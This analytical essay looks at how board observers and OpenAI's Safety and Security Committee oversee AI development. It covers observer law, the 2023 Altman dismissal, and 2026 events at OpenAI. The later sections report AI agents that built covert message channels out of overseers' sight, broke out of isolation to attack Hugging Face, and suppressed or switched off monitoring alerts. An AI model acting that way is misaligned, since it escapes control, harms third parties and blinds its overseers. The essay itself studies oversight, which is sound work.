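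An observer's duty to keep secrets also comes from the contract. In 2020 the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body, removed from its model contracts a requirement that observers treat information in a "fiduciary manner". Many companies now use their standard nondisclosure agreement instead. That works for an investor's observer, who mainly needs to report to the fund. A safety observer may need to warn a parent organisation or a regulator, so the contract should name whom the observer may tell.

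Observers also have less legal protection than directors. Delaware courts defer to a director's honest business judgment but not to an observer's, and the company doesn't automatically pay an observer's legal costs. An investor's observer usually relies on the fund's insurance. A safety observer without a fund would need similar coverage from someone else, because a person who could face a large legal bill alone has a reason to stay quiet.

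### Why an observer owes the company no duty

Observers ordinarily owe no fiduciary duty because they are not directors and do not control the company. Lawyers often cite a 2019 federal appeals court ruling for this point, although the court decided a narrower question.

Tibet Pharmaceuticals, which controlled a Chinese maker of traditional Tibetan medicines, offered 3 million shares to the public at $5.50 each. Its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares, named two non-voting observers, Hayden Zou and L. McCarthy Downs, whom the investment bank handling the sale had chosen. The statement did not disclose that the Chinese company had defaulted on a government loan and that a judgment required repayment within 60 days. A bank later auctioned off the Chinese company's assets, Nasdaq halted trading in Tibet's shares, and the price collapsed.

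Shareholders sued the observers under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes directors, and people "performing similar functions", liable for errors and omissions in a registration statement even if they did not mean to mislead anyone. The trial judge let the claim go ahead. Tibet had warned buyers that the observers might "significantly influence" matters before the board, and the judge thought they arguably had more influence than a director, who had only one vote.

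In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2019), the Third Circuit reversed the lower court's decision, with one of its three judges dissenting (CA3blog, *Two new opinions, two interlocutory appeals, and two dissents*). The majority held that directors are defined by their formal power to manage a company and the responsibilities that go with it. The board observers could not vote and owed shareholders no fiduciary duty, and shareholders could not vote them out.

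The court treated the absence of a fiduciary duty as a reason for its conclusion, not the question it had to answer. It looked only at how Tibet's registration statement described the observers, so it never decided whether Zou and Downs had influenced the board in practice. The judges added that the title of observer would not have protected the two observers if the document had given them a director's powers.

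An observer who gains real control can acquire duties. English law treats someone whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow as a "shadow director", with many of a director's duties and liabilities. Delaware has no such category, but its courts impose duties on an outsider who actually controls the board. The threshold is high. An Australian court found that Apple was not a shadow director of a company it had put under heavy pressure, because the company's own board still controlled strategy.

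Packin and Alon-Beck (2026), in *The Impact Observer*, propose a new kind of observer who would monitor whether a company keeps to its public mission. They advise companies to avoid shadow-director claims by limiting the role to listening and advising, with no veto. This is good advice for an investor who wants to avoid lawsuits, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety overseer. A company that wants an overseer to be able to stop decisions should grant that power openly and attach duties to it.

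Packin and Alon-Beck also argue that freedom from liability makes observers more candid, because nobody can blame them afterwards for a decision. This may be true of people who already want to speak, but freedom from blame also gives observers less reason to spend a weekend reading test results. Packin and Alon-Beck surveyed about a dozen lawyers and investors at a New York University event on social enterprise in June 2025. Most expected a mission observer to notice problems before the directors did, and a few feared the role would be cosmetic. These answers are forecasts by people who chose to attend the event, not reports of what observers had done.

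### How many funds use observers, and why

In late 2023, the National Venture Capital Association surveyed 147 finance chiefs of American venture funds. The results became public in January 2024 and include the most widely quoted figure on observers, that 82% of respondents reported using them. The survey also found that 21% of the firms planned to use more. Packin and Alon-Beck, two legal scholars who worked with the association on the survey, report in *The Board Whisperers* (2024) that every fund managing more than $500 million used observers, and take this as a sign that sophisticated investors favour the practice.

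Fund size alone could explain that pattern. The survey counted a fund as a user if it had an observer in at least one of its companies. If a fund had a 10% chance of having an observer at any one company, a fund with 10 companies would have a 65% chance of using at least one, and a fund with 40 companies would have a chance of almost 99%. The survey therefore shows that venture funds are familiar with observers, but it doesn't show how many start-ups have one. The researchers describe their samples as small and self-selected, and they collected no data on how the companies performed.

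*Board Observers*, a 2025 law review article by Packin and Alon-Beck, emphasises that investors use observers to gain influence and information, reduce legal risk, and comply with antitrust, foreign investment and pension rules. Observers also let a company keep its board small. Gasaway and Winter cite founders' increased bargaining power and reluctance to give up board seats, as well as larger funding rounds. The lead investor in a round may get a seat, while the others get an observer or quarterly updates. Some funds use the position to train a junior colleague.

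Lenders have started to ask for observers too. Packin and Alon-Beck cite a study by Hwang, Nili and McClane that found only 15 borrowers with such terms from 2011 to 2020, and another 14 in 2021. Some of these lenders gave up financial limits on the borrower in return for rights such as an observer seat. They evidently valued early information, though a lender can also refuse to extend the loan when the information is bad.

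Most of these reasons concern learning about a company easily or avoiding the burdens of a director. Investors who expect to need to stop a decision usually negotiate for votes or vetoes as well. Standard observer contracts have therefore developed to suit people who want to watch, and a company that copies one for its safety overseer will get terms that were not designed for someone who may need to stop a decision.

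Observers are very rare at listed US companies. Gasaway and Winter say this is because such companies must publish regular reports and investors have other ways to put pressure on them. If OpenAI went public, neither reason would apply to a safety observer, because financial reports contain little about how a model behaved in testing.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to measure how observers affect venture-backed companies, partly because the best data on start-up boards omit observers.

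*Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) covers 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. Ewens and Malenko took directors' names mainly from Form D, which companies file with the US securities regulator when they raise private capital. They then used a commercial database and their own searches to classify each director as an executive, an investor or an independent. Form D doesn't list observers, and the paper mentions them only in a footnote.

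In one study, control of the board usually passed from founders to investors in stages. At the first funding round, founders and other executives controlled 47% of boards. At the second, independent directors held the deciding vote on 36% of boards because neither side had a majority. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards.

According to the footnote, companies that wanted only advice from independent directors could make them observers or put them on an advisory board. Companies often give them the deciding vote instead, which suggests that founders and investors expect votes to matter when they disagree. Independent directors were also more common where an investor had a history of replacing chief executives, so companies seem to add a neutral vote when they expect a serious dispute.

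Investor control of boards has become less common. Among companies first funded in 2003, investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round, compared with about 25% among those first funded in 2013. Observer seats may have made up for some of this loss, which would fit Gasaway and Winter's account of stronger founders. Researchers can't tell from the data whether they did, but could find out if Form D included a question about observers.

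Two studies have measured how share prices respond to observers at listed companies, and they found opposite results. In *Are Boardroom Observers White Knights or Trojan Horses?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Choonsik Lee and Maniraj Muthyala describe their study of activist investors, who buy a large stake in a company to change how it is run. American rules require these investors to file a public statement of their plans and any board or observer seat they have obtained.

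After a filing announced an observer, the company's share price was lower than it would otherwise have been. In later years, companies with activists' observers were less likely to attract a takeover and more likely to go into liquidation or leave the stock exchange, and their profits tended to fall. Lee and Muthyala conclude that observers are a weak substitute for directors.

However, activists may accept an observer seat at companies where they already expect little success. To account for this, Lee and Muthyala used regional differences in how often shareholders sue directors. Activists based in litigious regions have a stronger reason to prefer an observer seat, whatever the state of the target company. The negative effect on share prices remained. This method works only if those activists do not differ in other ways that affect returns, such as the kind of company they choose or how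 aggressively they negotiate.

Blomkvist and Redor (2026), in *How do investors react to the appointment of board observers?*, found that share prices rose when companies announced board observers, and rose more when the observers brought useful resources or monitored managers.

The two findings may be compatible. Suppose a company's share price rises by 6% when an activist arrives without an observer seat and by 2% when one arrives with a seat. Share prices would then rise when observers are announced, as Blomkvist and Redor found, even though investors would have preferred something else, as Lee and Muthyala found. The studies also cover different kinds of observer, since an activist's observer may result from a tense compromise, while Blomkvist and Redor studied observer appointments in general.

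Neither study shows whether observers make companies safer, and an observer who persuaded a company to delay a dangerous product might well lower its share price.

*Why large listed companies use board observers* (Löflund, Redor and colleagues, 2025) examines why companies themselves want observers, using annual reports of the biggest French listed companies from 2010 to 2022. About a quarter of large French listed companies have an observer. French boards cannot have more than 18 members, at least 40% of directors must be women, and no more than a third may be over 70. Companies often make a valued director an observer when one of these limits would keep that person off the board. Smaller and younger companies also use the role to attract people who don't want a director's workload and legal risk.

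Some companies use the observer seat as a trial for a directorship, and roughly 25% of French observers later become directors. A safety observer who hoped for a board seat would have the same conflict of interest as an Anthropic trustee who hoped for a job at the company.

### Influence without a vote

Packin and Alon-Beck describe the observer's role as "control without formal control". This is plausible because start-up boards often decide by consensus, so an objection can matter even if the objector has no vote. The French companies also keep former directors as observers, which they probably wouldn't do if a seat without a vote were worthless.

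A Kellblog post describes a start-up board with five directors, where one investor has both a director and an observer. If the observer speaks as freely as the directors, that investor has two of the six voices, or 33% of the discussion instead of 20%. Because voting takes about a minute and discussion takes up the rest of the meeting, the post argues that observers should mostly stay quiet, answer questions when asked, and raise their own concerns with the chief executive before or after the meeting.

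But the author would give more room to speak to observers from lenders, because lenders can bankrupt the company, and to observers from large companies that might buy it. In both cases the board listens because of what the observer's employer could do. The retired French directors also had influence before they became observers. These examples suggest that observers mostly bring their influence with them and gain little from the seat itself.

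An investor can have several sources of influence, and a safety observer may have none of them. The table compares an investor's observer, a safety observer who holds no other office, and Zico Kolter.

| Source of influence | Investor's observer | Safety observer with no other office | Zico Kolter at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The fund can refuse to join the next funding round | None | None |
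| Vetoes | Investors can often block a sale of the company or a large investment | None unless the contract adds one | The safety committee's approval right |
| A colleague with a vote | A partner at the fund often sits on the board | None | Nine of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's board, but they may disagree with him |
| Choice of directors | Investors often elect some of the directors | None | One vote of eleven on the board that appoints the company's directors |

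The most important difference between investors' observers and AI safety observers is that investors supply money. Start-ups in Ewens and Malenko's sample typically raised capital every 1.6 years, so a founder who ignores an investor's observer may soon have to ask that investor for more money. An AI company needs nothing from its safety observer unless release requires the observer's approval.

Kolter's influence therefore depends mainly on the veto. Ewens and Malenko treat vetoes as a weaker form of control than board seats, because a veto lets investors block a sale or a new share issue but not start one. This limitation matters less for Kolter, because his committee can require safety measures as well as block releases.

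Unlike most investors, a safety observer who is a respected expert can influence managers by threatening to resign in protest, because managers know the resignation could seriously damage the company's reputation. But the observer can resign only once, and a nondisclosure agreement may prevent them from explaining why.

Researchers have not tested whether managers speak more openly in front of an observer who cannot block their plans. I see some reason to doubt it, because companies regularly negotiate a contractual right to ask observers to leave, which suggests that they are not comfortable discussing everything in front of an observer.

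### Why regulators care about access

American regulators now treat a board seat without a vote as important in itself. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, once covered only deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Congress has since extended the committee's powers to some smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, including investments that come with the right to appoint a board observer or with access to private technical information.

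In their December 2023 merger guidelines, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department also warned that a minority investor can harm competition even without controlling the company. The investor may influence how the company competes, learn its commercial secrets, or have less reason to compete with it. They mention the right to appoint an observer as one way this can happen. The Trump administration has kept the guidelines in force.

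These rules suggest that observers learn valuable information. They are weaker evidence that observers can change a company's decisions, because officials worry mainly about what an investor could do with the information elsewhere. A foreign investor could pass technical details to a government, and a competitor could change its own prices, but a safety observer can do little with the information alone.

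Officials have also considered using an observer as a safeguard. When Nano Dimension agreed to buy Desktop Metal, an American maker of 3D printers, a draft security agreement with the foreign investment committee provided for a non-voting observer on the board. This is probably the closest ordinary corporate example to an AI safety observer, because the purpose was to protect the public rather than an investment. But the government could penalise a company that broke such an agreement, whereas a safety observer appointed under a private contract has no comparable backing.

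### Microsoft's seat at OpenAI

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. Microsoft had neither a board seat nor an observer, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within days it had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him, and most of the staff threatened to accept. Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

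OpenAI announced on November 29 that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer seat on its board. Microsoft had exerted its greatest influence on the company before it had any right to attend board meetings, through its money, its computers and its ability to hire OpenAI's staff. The seat added earlier warning, so another sudden decision would be less likely to surprise Microsoft.

Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI soon created a conflict of interest. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded and run the AI company Inflection, along with much of Inflection's staff. Packin and Alon-Beck point out in *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that Microsoft's observer could attend OpenAI's meetings and report back to a company that had just hired a team from an OpenAI competitor. Observer contracts ordinarily let the company withhold sensitive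 papers in such cases, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the terms of the seat.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, after about eight months. It told OpenAI that the seat was no longer necessary because the new board had made enough progress, while Packin and Alon-Beck attribute the decision to pressure from regulators. Both explanations may be right, because Microsoft had less reason to go through a long antitrust investigation for a seat it valued less. OpenAI said it would instead keep its main investors and partners informed through regular meetings.

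Microsoft lost little influence by giving up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, since it kept its investment and its commercial agreements with the company. A safety observer with no other office would lose almost all influence if removed, and so needs protection from dismissal even more than a supervisory director does.

The antitrust question remained after the observer seat ended. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department filed a statement in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. American law bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, and the agencies argued that companies cannot avoid this ban by calling someone an observer. They filed the statement in the last days of the Biden administration, but the commission's two Republican members agreed with it. The statement is not a ruling, so the law remains unsettled.

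If courts accept the agencies' argument, the ban will affect safety observers as well as investors. It could prevent one expert from observing the boards of several AI developers, even if the expert had no commercial interest in any of them. Sharing an expert might otherwise make sense, because few people are qualified to question an AI developer's managers closely, and a shared observer could compare the companies' practices. Developers that wanted to share an expert would probably need to keep that person off their boards altogether, for example by having an outside body receive safety information from each company separately.

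## What OpenAI's overseers knew and did in 2023 and 2026

The nonprofit directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had much more formal power than Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have now. They were full directors of the organisation that controlled the business, and a majority of them could remove its chief executive. Yet some of them say managers withheld information from them, and Altman was back within five days. The present Safety and Security Committee, which has narrower powers, faced its hardest test so far in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

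### What the 2023 board learned, and from whom

In 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members and governed the business directly. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The three members from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

In May 2026 Toner testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She described this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that she too had doubted what managers told the board.

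Altman and Brockman ran the company and sat on the board, so they must have known about the ChatGPT launch. If Toner is right, outside directors did not know about it beforehand, even though they shared a board with the two executives. A board seat gives overseers the right to ask questions, but they can't ask about a launch they haven't heard of.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, gave a different account from Toner's in *The Economist* in 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection of events.

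Taylor and Summers have a fair point about ChatGPT itself, since hardly anyone expected it to become so popular and a manager could honestly have thought it too minor for a board agenda. But the chance of such a mistake is also why overseers shouldn't rely on managers to judge what is important. Volkswagen's managers apparently misjudged the diesel problem in much the same way.

Another episode is harder to explain as an oversight. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman had told the directors that a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety panel had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. She discovered this because she checked the records instead of accepting a summary. Part-time directors often lack the time to do that.

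The board's most damaging information came from executives who bypassed Altman. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described sending the three outside directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussion.

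Sutskever knew the outside directors well because he sat on the board with them. Altman is now the only executive on the Foundation's board, so a worried research chief no longer has that natural way to reach Kolter and Christiano. Taking the other executives off the board made it more independent, but it also removed the way earlier boards got their best information.

### Why the dismissal failed

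On Friday, November 17, 2023, the three outsiders and Sutskever removed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. The board made Murati interim chief executive and replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

By Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

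The directors' decision failed, although nobody legally overturned it, because OpenAI could not operate without its staff or Microsoft's computers, and both the staff and Microsoft sided with Altman. Employees also stood to lose money if the company collapsed, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

The directors made their position worse by explaining almost nothing. Toner later said they had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. They may well have been right, but their secrecy left staff and investors with a vague accusation and no evidence, while Altman's supporters could point to the visible damage.

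The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

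This is the strongest evidence against treating Altman's 2023 firing as a safety dispute, and no particular release was at issue. But an overseer who can't trust the chief executive's reports can't judge safety, so the lawyers' explanation and Toner's are more similar than they seem. OpenAI has not published the full report, and the directors who commissioned it joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

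The crisis is a poor guide to what would happen if an overseer blocked a single model. It began when the old board removed a popular chief executive without warning. A committee that held up a release would delay it by a few weeks, which is unlikely to make 700 people resign.

### Kolter's two requests for delay

Kolter testified in the same trial that the safety committee had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay of models. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had also ended up delaying models. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

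The informal delays may be more encouraging, because a manager who expects such questions has a reason to send complete papers the first time.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the committee asked for delays only when they did little harm to the company or when managers already had doubts. Kolter did not say which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The lack of pushback would be much stronger evidence of respect if the committee's requests had made the company miss an important launch date.

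Kolter was under oath, and his claim was specific enough for others at OpenAI to contradict. But Musk was trying to prove that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so Kolter, as chair of the nonprofit's safety committee, had some reason to present the committee as effective.

All the delays he described happened before a release, when the committee had something specific to review. The Hugging Face incident began in testing, months before anyone would have asked the committee to approve the models involved.

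### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

Most of what outsiders know about the weeks before the attack comes from OpenAI's later disclosures, which Not For Private Gain collected in early September 2026. The table shows what happened and who is known to have been aware of it at the time. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have been aware |
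|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents working on separate tasks began using an improvised message board | A team at OpenAI noticed messages as early as May but did not understand what they meant |
| June 27 | OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that they did not need to stop it | The staff who responded |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server, and the repair happened to erase the message board | The staff who dealt with the crash |
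| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests, and at about this time the agents found another way to communicate | Staff knew about the crash; nobody is known to have noticed the new channel |
| A weekend in July, apparently July 11 and 12 | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| About a week later | OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible | Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and reported it to the police |
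| July 21 | OpenAI announced the incident | The public |

A right to information would not have helped the committee that weekend, because OpenAI's managers did not know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

The earlier warnings, by contrast, came early enough for the committee to act. OpenAI's staff knew on June 27 that something was wrong and on July 4 that agents had brought down a server. If someone had told the committee on June 27, it would have had ten days before the tests resumed. It might have accepted the staff's advice and changed nothing. But Kolter knows the subject well enough to have asked what the agents were doing on that server, and someone would have had to look to give him a good answer.

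The messages noticed in May are an intermediate case. Staff had no obvious reason to report messages they didn't understand, so the committee would probably have learned of them only if staff had been required to report a fixed list of events.

OpenAI was also losing people who might have written a warning for the committee. Its head of safety systems announced days before the attack that he was leaving. The *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, says that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks, shortly before the attack.

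### What is known about the committee's part

OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation into the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. The coalition could attribute no other role in these events to the committee. The coalition asked OpenAI to publish whatever managers told the committee about the earlier failures and what the committee did in response.

Overseeing an investigation is useful if the committee sees all the evidence. In November, California's lawsuit over the attack raised doubt about how much evidence was available. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

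These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the picture they give. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the Attorney General. The claim about other labs has some support, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

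Outsiders can still ask whether managers told the committee about most of the 80 incidents. If they did, the committee let testing continue, which could be defensible if most of the incidents were trivial. If they did not, the committee was overseeing a much smaller problem than the real one, and its information failed in the way that Wirecard's did.

California is suing the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, so the overseers' own organisation must now defend the conduct it was supposed to check. Lawyers for both will probably want as few new documents as possible about what people knew, but Kolter and Christiano need such documents to do their job.

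Even a committee with full access would depend on monitoring that does not always work. The Attorney General noted that in early October OpenAI reported finding agents in use inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Reports to the committee would be missing any alerts that agents had suppressed.

### The pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in the two months after the attack. The committee may have demanded these pauses, approved them, or only heard about them. Not For Private Gain looks for evidence that the committee used its powers, but treats the August pause as the company's own decision.

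| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and promises to update its safety rules |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 9 | Christiano joins the safety committee |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |

Neither of Kolter's formal requests can explain any of this, because he testified about them in May. The committee may still have influenced the pause, even though managers announced it themselves. They might have expected the committee to ask for a halt and preferred to announce one first. They also had other reasons to stop, including the company's rules for Critical models and the public outcry over the attack.

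Astra was a harder test than the pauses because delaying it would have been expensive. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the launch as the start of the "AGI era", an era of AI with broadly human-level abilities. OpenAI released the model six days after restarting its largest training run and six weeks after disclosing the attack. The committee's role in the decision remains unclear.

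Christiano joined too late to take part in that review. If the committee approved Astra, every member except Kolter sat on the board of a company that was about to launch its most important product.

Less than two weeks after the launch, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The committee could still have read the assessments if OpenAI had written them, but otherwise it had to judge a model at the highest risk level without one of the most relevant documents.

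In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In June, staff had seen suspicious activity and let the test continue, so the pause suggests that OpenAI had become more cautious. Christiano had joined the committee only 11 days before the pause began. He may have influenced it, but so may California's investigation, which had begun by early September, and OpenAI's embarrassment over the events of July.

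OpenAI has since cut off live internet access for frontier training and built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review would give the committee a regular chance to ask questions well before a model reaches the public. OpenAI could make the committee's power to halt much more practical by letting the committee's chair send halt orders to the central system.

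### A letter from three dismissed researchers

Employees can also inform a committee without going through managers. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote a letter to the safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council in October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it examined the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, so he had worked on the investigation that the committee was supposed to oversee. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

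Korbak and colleagues also told the committee about the other two dismissals. They said Balesni had been working with people at other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to humans, in discussion with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They said Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and immediately reported that she had opened a sensitive message by accident. All three denied being the source of a leak to the news site *The Information*.

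OpenAI said an investigation had found that the dismissed staff "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further details. A company must be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, and employment cases often look different once both sides' evidence is available.

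The researchers write that internal policies on working with outside investigators were still developing during the investigation, so Korbak might have believed he was following the rules while managers believed he was breaking them. The committee could have prevented some of this confusion by approving written rules for contact with METR before the investigation began.

Much of the letter is about current OpenAI employees. Korbak and his co-authors asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, stop making models harder to monitor, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They argued that employees could not know what was allowed if conduct that was normal one month could get them fired the next.

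The committee could reasonably have looked into whether losing Korbak had damaged the METR work and whether any employee had since held back a safety concern, without deciding who was right about the dismissals. It is not clear from the public statements on each side whether it looked into either question.

The three researchers wrote to the committee only after they had lost their jobs, when they had less to fear but no longer had access to new information. Pav Gill's evidence about Wirecard also became public only after he had left. A committee that hears mainly from former employees will learn a good deal about past problems but very little about current ones. OpenAI's safety committee needs a confidential channel for current employees, with protection from dismissal for using it.

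### Outside assessors

The arrangement that may help the committee most began in November, when OpenAI named the first four organisations on the 16th and described them as embedded assessors, meaning they work inside the company. Altman had promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

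| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and preliminary plans to test its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
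| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; the safety committee gets the full findings |

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, published unusually clear terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can examine several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and records of past training and tests. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI approves each team member and may ask for redactions before publication, but the committee receives the complete findings.

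The committee gains most from results about models that OpenAI has not released. Transluce may not publish those results, so the committee may be the only body independent of the company's managers that reads them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on such models.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, they first try to settle it with Transluce's contact at the company. Transluce can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the safety committee and, if that is not enough, to the committee directly. But OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for additional access, and Transluce does not describe the committee's view as binding. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives the company a reason to limit its refusals.

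The terms for talking to employees are weaker. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under the German rule on audit committees, managers learn of a department head's answer after it is given, whereas OpenAI's managers learn of the conversation beforehand, when they can still discourage the employee.

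Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo may disclose that the company has declined to confirm something. The rule concerns publication, so it need not stop Apollo from passing an employee's warning to the safety committee. OpenAI should state that assessors may pass on such warnings without waiting for a final report.

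Critics think the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders notice things they would otherwise miss. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the voluntary effort, but agreed that the assessors did not have employee-level access.

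OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Outsiders with full access could leak the methods behind a valuable product, so some caution is reasonable. But OpenAI could give the committee wider access than the assessors without that risk, because the committee's members already owe duties to the Foundation.

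The first public dispute came within weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's whole scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

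Apollo had planned a much broader study, covering training, testing and use by OpenAI's staff, because a model might behave well in one and badly in another (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). A narrow study could still be accurate about the part it covers, but OpenAI's managers or the committee might mistake a clean result from one part of training for evidence about the rest.

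Disputes like this one give the safety committee a chance to use its influence without stopping a release or dismissing anyone. It would only have to tell managers that it needs a wider study before it can judge the next model. OpenAI lists dispute resolution among the protocols for the whole programme, so Apollo can probably appeal to the committee, as Transluce can.

### The first annual mission report

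The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The restructuring took effect in late October 2025, so the first report was due around late October 2026. By early December there was no clear sign that OpenAI had published it, though it could have done so without attracting much attention.

Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to include the contract defining the committee's approval right, how much staff and money OpenAI provides for the committee, and a list of the times the committee required safeguards or delayed a model. The coalition also wanted the nonprofit board's written resolution on the committee's authority. Publishing these would do OpenAI little harm unless they showed that the committee was weaker than people assume.

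The most useful addition would be the date the committee first heard about each serious incident in 2026. Readers could then compare when staff knew of a problem with when the overseers did, which is currently impossible for any of the events before the attack.

The company writes this report, so its managers would be describing how well their own overseers perform. The committee could instead publish a few pages of its own, as audit committees at listed companies often do. When he joined, Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but so far outsiders can verify very little about his committee.
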